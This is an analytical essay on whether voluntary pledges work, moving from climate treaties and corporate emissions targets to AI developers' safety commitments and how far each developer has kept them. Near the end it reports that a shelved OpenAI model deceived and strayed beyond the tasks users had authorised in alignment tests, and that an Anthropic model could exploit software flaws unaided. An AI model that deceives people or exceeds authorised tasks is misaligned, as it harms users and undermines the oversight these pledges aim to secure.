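A government that faces no penalty might promise a lot and do little. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, looked for signs of this by surveying more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences, many of them with decades of experience.

In *Will Paris Succeed?*, Clark describes how the experts rated their own country's pledge and those of other countries. For ambition, they compared what a country had promised with what it could feasibly do given its economic strength. For credibility, they judged whether the government could and would carry out the promise. To help officials be candid, the researchers promised anonymity and grouped experts' ratings of their own countries by continent. They then tested which characteristics of a country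 were associated with higher ratings.

Countries with more ambitious pledges were also rated more credible. Europe ranked first on both measures, while the United States and Brazil ranked last on credibility and near the bottom on ambition. Dannenberg told Inside Climate News (*Is the Paris Agreement Working?*) that the link between ambition and credibility was the most surprising result, because theory had led the team to expect ambitious pledges to be less credible.

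The quality of a country's political institutions, meaning how well they keep policy stable for long periods, explained more of the variation in credibility than anything else the researchers tested. Economic factors, such as the cost of cutting emissions, income from fossil fuels or exposure to climate damage, were statistically unimportant. When explaining their countries' pledges, experts from rich countries mostly cited climate change, while those from elsewhere often cited air pollution and economic growth. Some of these pledges may therefore be like the safety work that pays for itself, which a company would do without a pact.

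Experts like these know things that are hard to find in documents, such as whether a ministry can enforce a rule or whether the next government is likely to scrap it. But they were predicting compliance, which nobody had yet observed. They could be overconfident, as the study acknowledges, or too generous to their own countries. An expert who thinks well of Europe in general might rate it highly on both ambition and credibility, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated in practice.

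The finding about institutions has a similar problem. If experts believe that well-run countries keep their promises, they will rate those countries as credible, and good institutions will then correlate with high credibility ratings. This correlation would be evidence of what experts believe, which may well be correct, but not of whether well-run countries actually keep their promises.

The result on costs doesn't rule out that costs matter, because countries choose their own targets and can promise less if cuts are expensive. If every country adjusted its target perfectly in this way, all the pledges would be equally credible, and credibility would be unrelated to cost even though cost had determined what each country promised.

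The experts' rankings partly match WRI's figures. The experts ranked the United States and Brazil last, and both are off course. They ranked Australia and South Africa fairly high, and both are on course. But they ranked the EU first, and it has to double its pace to meet its pledge. This is only a rough comparison, because the survey ended in 2020 and nearly all countries updated their pledges the following year. A government might have been on course for the pledge the experts judged and then fallen behind a harder one.

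### The case that ambition and compliance pull apart

Stankovic, Hovi and Skodvin (2023), in *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance*, warn that pressing governments to promise more could weaken the agreement. It relies on social pressure because it has no way to enforce targets. A government under pressure can easily announce a more ambitious target, but it may be unwilling or unable to meet it. If many governments miss their targets this way, people may lose confidence in the agreement as a whole. The pressure also undermines governments' freedom to set targets that suit domestic conditions, which is part of why so many countries joined.

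Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ambition Trap*, find that the more ambitious a country's nationally determined contribution (NDC) is, the less likely the country is to implement it. In an experiment they ran in five large democracies, people cared far more about whether a government was likely to meet its climate target than about how demanding the target was. If voters elsewhere think the same way, a government that overpromises could lose support at home even without an international penalty.

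This seems to contradict the survey, probably partly because "ambitious" has different meanings. The survey measured ambition against a country's economic strength. Many other assessments measure it against what the climate goal requires, so a pledge can be ambitious by one measure but not the other.

The two claims can also both be true, because one compares different countries and the other is about a single country promising more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run country has a 90% chance of achieving a 30% cut and an 80% chance of achieving a 40% cut. A badly run country has a 60% chance of achieving a 10% cut and a 40% chance of achieving a 20% cut. If the first promises 40% and the second promises 10%, the bolder pledge is more credible, by 80% to 60%. Yet either country would be less likely to keep its pledge if it promised more. The survey therefore doesn't show what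 would happen if someone pushed a particular government to raise its target.

This only partly resolves the conflict, because Tørstad and colleagues also compare pledges from different countries. Current performance supports their findings better than the survey's. Four of the five G20 members on course to meet their 2030 targets have targets above their 2022 emissions, and most of the countries that need steep cuts are behind. The survey's conclusion could still hold, since the 2030 targets are not yet due and institutions may matter more over decades than over a few years.

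People can also worry too much about missed targets. Victor argues that some attempts to cut emissions will fail because nobody has tried them before, and that a rigid test would treat an honest failure the same as a refusal to try. *Making and breaking promises*, a philosophical article about gaps between countries' pledges and their policies, examines how a strict rule that the two must match would affect emissions in the long run. A government can obey such a rule by strengthening its policies or by weakening its pledge, and weakening the pledge improves measured compliance without helping the climate.

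### What a comparison of Kyoto and Paris can support

Kyoto's perfect record isn't directly comparable with the five out of 14 under Paris, so the difference doesn't show that binding targets work better. The Kyoto figure is a final count, and countries could comply by buying units abroad. On domestic emissions alone, 27 out of 36 met their targets. The Paris figure is a forecast, made several years before the deadline, of whether countries will reach targets that many of them set much higher.

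The comparison also involves only two treaties, which differ in far more than their legal form. Kyoto's targets covered industrialised countries, while Paris targets also cover China, India and almost everyone else. Kyoto's targets applied to emissions over five years, whereas many Paris targets apply to a single year and some don't limit emissions at all. There was a financial crisis during Kyoto's first round, and there has been a pandemic and a war in Ukraine under Paris.

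Cheaper clean energy makes the comparison harder still. UNEP says solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. A government today can meet a target with solar panels that would have been unaffordable in 2008, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of Paris. But Victor argues that credible pledges encourage companies to invest in new technology, which makes it cheaper for everyone. If that happened, some of the fall in prices is an effect of the agreement, and removing it from the comparison would understate what Paris achieved. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as they did for Kyoto, because there are hardly any non-members.

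Some conclusions don't depend on comparing Kyoto with Paris. Under both treaties, the countries that complied most easily were mainly those that had promised the least, including Russia in both cases. Neither approach to setting targets produced deep enough cuts. The negotiated Kyoto targets gave countries billions of tonnes of "hot air", meaning emission allowances beyond what they needed, and the targets governments chose for themselves under Paris together lead to about 2.6°C of warming.

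A more tentative conclusion is that the legal status of a target affects how governments fail. Canada is the best example because its record under both treaties can be compared without the differences between countries getting in the way. It was heading for a miss under Kyoto and withdrew. It is heading for a miss under Paris, a large one by its own projections, but it has stayed, kept reporting and published the figures that show the shortfall. The two cases differ in other ways, since different parties were in power and Canada would gain little by leaving Paris, where missing the target has so few consequences. But that second difference comes from the agreement's design. A government that can miss its target without a penalty has less reason to leave, and its failure stays on the public record.

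## Whether evidence about countries applies to companies

Kyoto and Paris bind governments, but AI safety pledges come from companies, so the treaty record is a good guide to AI only if companies treat their promises roughly as governments do. Unlike Canada under Paris, a company that is likely to miss its target doesn't have to publish the figures that show it. The company can rewrite the promise or stop mentioning it. Companies have been making voluntary environmental promises for more than thirty years, so their behavior can be compared with that of governments.

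### How companies differ from countries

Nearly 200 countries belong to the Paris Agreement, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. According to Lawfare, every major one except xAI belongs to a single industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A small group should find it easier to keep a promise, because the members can watch each other and each gets a bigger share of the benefit from its own restraint. But a small group also suffers more when one company refuses to join. Companies also risk an antitrust suit if they agree to limit what they produce, which governments may do openly.

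On balance, the faster pace of AI development makes pledges less likely to be kept. The accounts for Kyoto's first commitment period closed almost twenty years after governments agreed the targets, whereas a developer may meet the condition that triggers an if-then commitment within months of writing it. The people who made the promise will probably still be in charge, which helps. However, a promise written for one generation of models can be obsolete by the next, and a company can rewrite its policy without a legislature's approval.

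AI risk is also much harder to measure than emissions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, whereas small changes to the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The paper cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which says that such tests can't currently certify a system as safe. A developer that promises to keep risk below some level therefore has a lot of room to decide that it has succeeded. A promise to publish a report is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the report exists.

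Companies have more control than governments over whether they keep their promises. A government that promises to cut emissions depends on millions of drivers, farmers and factory owners, but a developer decides whether to release its own model. Chayes and Chayes consider incapacity one of the main causes of broken treaties. A company that promised to delay a release can't easily use that excuse, though it is more plausible if the company promised a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

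Governments answer to voters, and companies answer to investors, customers and staff. It's hard to say in advance which group is stricter. AI researchers with rare skills can threaten to leave, which gives each of them more leverage than a single voter has. However, none of the corporate studies below measured pressure from staff. Investors are easier to study, and the evidence about them is discouraging.

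Probably the most important difference is that governments have power over companies. Canada can force a Canadian company to cut its emissions, but no higher authority can force Canada to cut its own. A company may therefore keep a voluntary promise to show that a law is unnecessary, a motive that governments mostly lack. That motive depends on a believable threat of a law, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states are wary of regulating AI too aggressively because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Governments can also use their power to discourage a pledge, as they did with the world's largest banks in 2024 and 2025.

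### What happened to companies' 2020 climate targets

*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Most corporate targets are not yet due, but many came due in 2020.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced what happened to the 2020 emissions targets that 1,041 companies had reported to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate data. To leave out trivial promises, they kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

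| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped reporting on that target before giving a final result. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair. In 2020, its financial statements left out the 2020 target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

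Some companies that dropped a target were doing well and had moved on to a harder one. But many would have failed. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check the dropped targets that were fixed cuts in tonnes, and found that 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. If the rest were similar, about 200 of the 320 companies that dropped targets missed them. This raises total failures to roughly 290 companies, or 28%, more than three times the recorded rate. Even 28% may be too low, because the companies supplied the data themselves, and a company that met one target while quietly dropping another counted as a success.

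Companies in low-carbon industries, such as health care and finance, met their targets most often. Materials and energy companies did worst. Only two energy companies recorded a failure, but 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared. Companies whose emissions got more media coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. More ambitious targets were no more likely to end in a recorded failure, although companies could have dropped hard targets before missing them. This differs from the pattern under the Paris Agreement.

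Surprisingly, companies did worse in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure to succeed may make dropping a target less damaging than openly missing it. Alternatively, companies in other countries may have exaggerated their successes.

The missed targets drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and 26 of those companies admitted it. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear). Across all the companies that missed their targets, the failure had no clear effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced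 the targets.

The news stories may have hurt FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around that time, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, investors punish the companies that own up.

A country would find it harder than a company to drop a target unnoticed. The Paris committee can publicly name a government that fails to submit a required report, and journalists and campaigners follow national targets closely. In this respect, the treaty record probably overstates how well voluntary pledges would work among ordinary companies. But there are few frontier developers and they are in the news every day, so a silent breach by one of them is more likely to come to light, at least if the promise concerns something outsiders can see.

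### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks tried making climate promises together through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with UN backing and grew to nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). At its peak, its members held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members promised to steer their lending towards net zero emissions by 2050.

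Big banks began leaving the UN-backed net-zero banking alliance in late 2024, fearing antitrust lawsuits, and more left after Donald Trump took office in January 2025 (Singapore Law Watch, *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap*, 2025). Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke competition law (Reuters, *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). The departures started in the United States and then spread to Canada and other countries (ESG Dive, 2025).

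The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. Its April 2025 guidance gave banks more flexibility (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). The alliance paused its work in August and closed on 3 October. A sister group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after its largest member, BlackRock, left. That October, the group stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

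Many banks that left the alliance kept their own targets. Wells Fargo dropped its 2030 and 2050 goals, but the other five major US banks still had theirs when the Sierra Club published *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Across the wider economy, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks "remain the exception". These reports show that companies still have targets, which is much weaker evidence that they keep their pledges than meeting those targets would be.

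The order of departures suggests that domestic political pressure predicted which governments left. Nobody has separated that pressure from the cost of keeping the promise, so this is only a plausible reading of one case. If it is right, AI pledges would be vulnerable. Nearly two hundred other governments stayed in the Paris Agreement when the United States left, but most of the leading AI developers are American, and a political shift in Washington would affect all of those companies at once.

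### Two industry programmes without penalties

Neither the 2020 targets nor the banking alliance shows what companies would have done without a pledge. Two older studies address this question by comparing companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar companies that did not.

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so every company suffered for the worst one's mistakes. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each set its own goals and graded its own progress. The association didn't require outside checks of those grades and had not expelled any member for poor performance.

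King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. US law already required the plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirtier than expected if it emitted more. They compared how fast members and non-members improved.

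Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar companies and improved no faster. In some tests they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that joining didn't speed up a company's own progress. The programme may still have helped the industry as a whole. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would not show this benefit.

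King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's safety body, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear body had fewer members, they competed less with each other, and it could call on a government regulator, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) proposes nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete fiercely.

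The second programme, Climate Challenge, was a deal between US power companies and the Department of Energy that ran from 1995 to 2000. The industry's main trade association openly wanted to show that new laws were unnecessary. Each company chose its own commitment, reported on it every year, faced no penalty for missing it, and could leave at any time.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 power companies, of which 62 joined the voluntary agreement at its launch ceremony, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. As with Kyoto, members might have cut emissions anyway, so the researchers first used each company's earlier characteristics to estimate how likely it was to join early or late. They then tested whether those likelihoods were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

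Overall, members did no better than non-members. Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-members did, while late joiners did not, though there were only 21 late joiners, too few to rule out a small effect. The size of the early joiners' cut is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1%, but in their worked example, emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which would be a 70% cut.

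Early joiners came from states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental laws. These companies were also more prominent, spent more on dealing with regulators and had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested even less in those controls than the companies that never joined. They may have signed mainly to avoid standing out, since one campaign group had listed a power company among the worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

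Similarly, the first companies to sign the White House AI commitments have scored higher than the later ones. But political pressure and earlier investment seem to explain why early joiners performed well, so signing early is probably more a sign of those conditions than a cause of good performance. A government that talked a reluctant company into signing on the first day would get an early joiner without either condition.

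Companies also have to believe both the threat of regulation and the promise to withhold it. German industry agreed in 1995 to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, and in return the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, which compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, finds that companies and regulators carry out such deals when the regulator can credibly commit to them. Divided political power makes that harder. This is a particular problem for American AI pledges, because Congress, the states and the next president can each undo what a company expected in return.

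### Is climate the right model for AI?

People who write about AI governance disagree about how much to learn from climate policy. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, wants governments to start negotiating binding AI agreements now, since it took 21 annual climate conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. Governments began the talks that led to Kyoto before scientists had reached a firm consensus, so disagreement about AI risk is no reason to wait. Perlo also says many countries missed their Kyoto targets, which the final accounts contradict, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on this claim.

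Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more cautious. It credits the Paris Agreement with getting nearly every country to join, but warns that countries can set weak targets and leave the work to others. It adds that most experts who compare the two fields favour an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, over a treaty. That idea applies fairly well to companies too, since a trusted scientific body would help anyone judging whether a developer has kept its pledges.

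Carbon markets are a more ambitious model. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in frontier AI, backed by random audits and rising penalties. Computing power is an attractive target because outsiders can measure it, which they can't do with risk, but it only roughly indicates danger. Scholefield and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so regulators would have to keep revising the limits. A permit market would also need a law behind it, so it would replace voluntary pledges rather than strengthen them.

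The case against the analogy is that climate cooperation has advantages AI lacks. act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that most global problems get easier with time, because countries deal with each other repeatedly and the damage eventually makes cooperation look worthwhile. With AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, the winner may gain so much so quickly that there is no second chance to cooperate. This is a serious objection to copying a system like Paris, which relies on countries raising their targets every five years, but a weaker reason to ignore the climate record. If climate promises fall short even with repeated rounds and visible damage, AI pledges without those advantages should do no better.

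Others think we can learn as much from climate activists' mistakes as from their successes. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that many colleagues long saw China as an obstacle to climate action, with some justification. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. Developers who assume that a Chinese rival would never show restraint could be making the same mistake, though delaying a model, unlike selling solar panels, usually isn't profitable.

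The most hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Jehn (2026) credits it with cutting the substances it covers by almost 100%, and all 197 parties, including every country that ever produced them in quantity, have adopted it. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how governments first signed a convention in 1985 that required cooperation but no direct action. They added the controls two years later. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

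*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the conditions that made this possible: scientists agreed about the danger, manufacturers had alternatives, and poorer countries received money and technology. AI meets few of them. Experts still disagree about how serious the risks are, and a developer has no safe substitute that earns as much as the model it is holding back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The point about actors applies more to AI in general than to the frontier, where a few companies do most of the development.

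Montreal is therefore a good model for only some AI promises. Filtering out requests for help with weapons is a bit like switching to a different refrigerant, because the developer can keep selling its product at a modest extra cost. A shared rule for such promises could work about as well as it did for ozone, provided that outsiders can check compliance. The record of Kyoto and Paris is a better guide to promises to stop developing a model, because they leave the developer no such substitute.

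## Which promises AI developers have kept

If the climate record is a good guide, AI developers should have kept the promises that required little sacrifice and struggled with those that required more, and on the whole they have. Every company that signed the White House commitments tells the public what its models can do, and most of the well-known developers have published a safety framework. Far fewer promised in their frameworks to stop both building and releasing a model that is too dangerous, and at least four of those companies have since weakened or dropped the promise. The main reason for caution about this pattern is that many of the easier promises are promises to publish, and outsiders can see what a company publishes much more easily than what it does.

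### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The eight commitments were worded too loosely to mark each as kept or broken, so they split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a phrase in the text. One question is whether a company does internal red-teaming, meaning its own staff attack a model to find out what harm it could do. A company earned a point on a question if documents it published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the phrase described, and leaks, news stories and outside research didn't count.

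Two researchers separately judged each of 16 companies on 30 questions. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

A company can keep a promise and still score zero, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For example, a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero for weight security. Companies could also earn points for fairly small steps, so a point doesn't prove good conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

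Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information | 53% |
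| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights come from the same paper. Its introduction gives 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while its detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Weight security has the lowest score either way. Some of the zeros are unsurprising, since several signatories barely develop their own models, and a company that described its defences in full would be helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its defences without revealing too much.

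The 92% for labelling is too high. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them the points automatically. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13%. Apple's low score is partly due to having less time, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence five months after it signed. The gap between the two 2023 groups is harder to explain by time, since both had more than fifteen months.

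The July signatories' higher scores probably have more to do with the kind of company that signed first than with signing early. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September group's average. Inflection is only one case, but its score suggests that signing early does little to raise a company's score unless it is also a large AI developer with staff to run tests and report the results.

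Companies described their own compliance more favourably than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, towards the promise to reward people who find weaknesses in AI systems. It didn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no credit. Meta said it had met the promise to share safety information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what a company had made public.

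### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company's safety framework was due by the French summit of February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out the commitments.

Several companies published at the last moment. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Here is how the sixteen original signatories did:

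| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the end of February 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft on time and a final version late | xAI |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The last row is based on METR's December 2025 count, which lists twelve companies with frameworks. Ten are original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four organisations that joined later, so twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. The count has probably changed little since. In June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These two matter more than most of the other signatories without frameworks because both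 are among the leading developers in their regions.

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found a week after the summit that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept it, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples. Most of sixteen means at least nine, and only six had published nothing, so at least three companies that did publish must also have fallen short. The test is strict, since a company that missed one part counts as a failure.

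The most demanding promise in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks can't be kept below the company's own limit. METR lists only six frameworks with conditions for halting both release and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting a release, Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

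Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework, but only six included both halves of the central promise in it. A company could still honour any part it left out, because it had signed the Seoul text itself, but its staff would have no procedure for doing so.

Companies take longer to carry out a safety framework than to publish one. Two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answers, so these labels may partly reflect how generously companies judge themselves.

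### The July 2026 review

On 7 July 2026, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* described a third-party review which found that leading developers had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The review was almost certainly the index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Axios covered the index the same day in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

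The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew about. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

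Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure general safety practice, not whether companies keep their promises, so a company that breaks an ambitious promise can still get a better grade than one that keeps a weak promise.

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if a model approached the company's danger limits. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also backslid on its pause commitments.

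METR counted six companies whose frameworks had both kinds of halting condition, and these are four of them. The index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. Twenty companies pledged in Seoul to hold back a model whose risks were too high. So at most two of the twenty have a full promise to halt in their own framework that no reviewer has reported as weakened.

Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that its customers can build their own controls into its models, and that letting a few companies privately decide what is safe is also risky. The experts' opinions clearly affect the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

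The experts also claim that these changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which is much harder to check because it depends on whether other companies would have acted differently if the pledges hadn't changed. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. It doesn't grade how well they protect their model weights, because they disclose so little about it.

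NPR's word "quietly" is also only partly right, since Anthropic announced its change and explained it at length. The word better fits a company that publishes a new version of its policy without pointing out that a promise is missing, though anyone who compares the versions can still see the change.

### Promises that companies broke, dropped or kept late

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. The team's two leaders had left earlier that month, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

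"Broken silently" seems the best label for OpenAI's promise, although the evidence comes from unnamed insiders. The promise also specified only an amount and an end date, not a schedule, so OpenAI could have said in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, though that was hard to believe once it had disbanded the team.

Mistral and Z.ai also seem to belong under "broken silently". In Seoul, each promised its own framework, with its own limits, by February 2025, and neither had one sixteen months later. Z.ai has signed a set of Chinese industry commitments on AI safety, and Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but neither document is the company's own framework.

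xAI kept its promise late. It published a draft for the summit that applied only to future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that this deadline had passed without one. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the summit and more than three months after xAI's own deadline.

Google's record with Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report for each significant new model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians rejected this explanation in an open letter that August, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

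Google kept its promise late if "release" means the day the public can use a model, but on time if it means the day the company declares the model finished, which was in June. The first reading is more sensible because the public faced whatever risks the model had from March onwards. Better wording in the promise would have prevented the argument.

Google also openly dropped a much older promise. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project, it said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that Google removed this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. These promises concern what a company will sell and to whom, rather than whether a model is safe to release. But keeping them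 means turning down large contracts, so they are a fair test of whether companies keep promises that cost them money.

### When companies held models back

Companies have also made large sacrifices for safety, in some cases without having clearly promised to. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problems reportedly included deception and difficulty staying within the tasks users had authorised.

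OpenAI's framework may have required this decision. Under it, the company has pledged not to release a model with "High" capabilities, meaning ones that significantly increase the risk of severe harm, until it has sufficiently reduced that risk. The required safeguards include ones against misalignment. But Jain's explanation referred to company standards, which may be stricter than the framework or just different from it. The decision counts as a kept promise, and one of the most expensive on record, only if the framework required it. Otherwise it is good conduct but weak evidence of whether pledges work.

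OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The delay was costly but short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when its head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was roughly what Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause would have required, but the company had dropped that promise nine months earlier.

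The pause is also too recent to judge. It covers only general release, so a company that stops selling new models to the public can still train and use them itself.

Anthropic made a similar decision earlier, in spring 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy doesn't seem to have required the restriction. A separate document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, does cover cyberattacks, so it is more likely to have required the restriction, if any document did.

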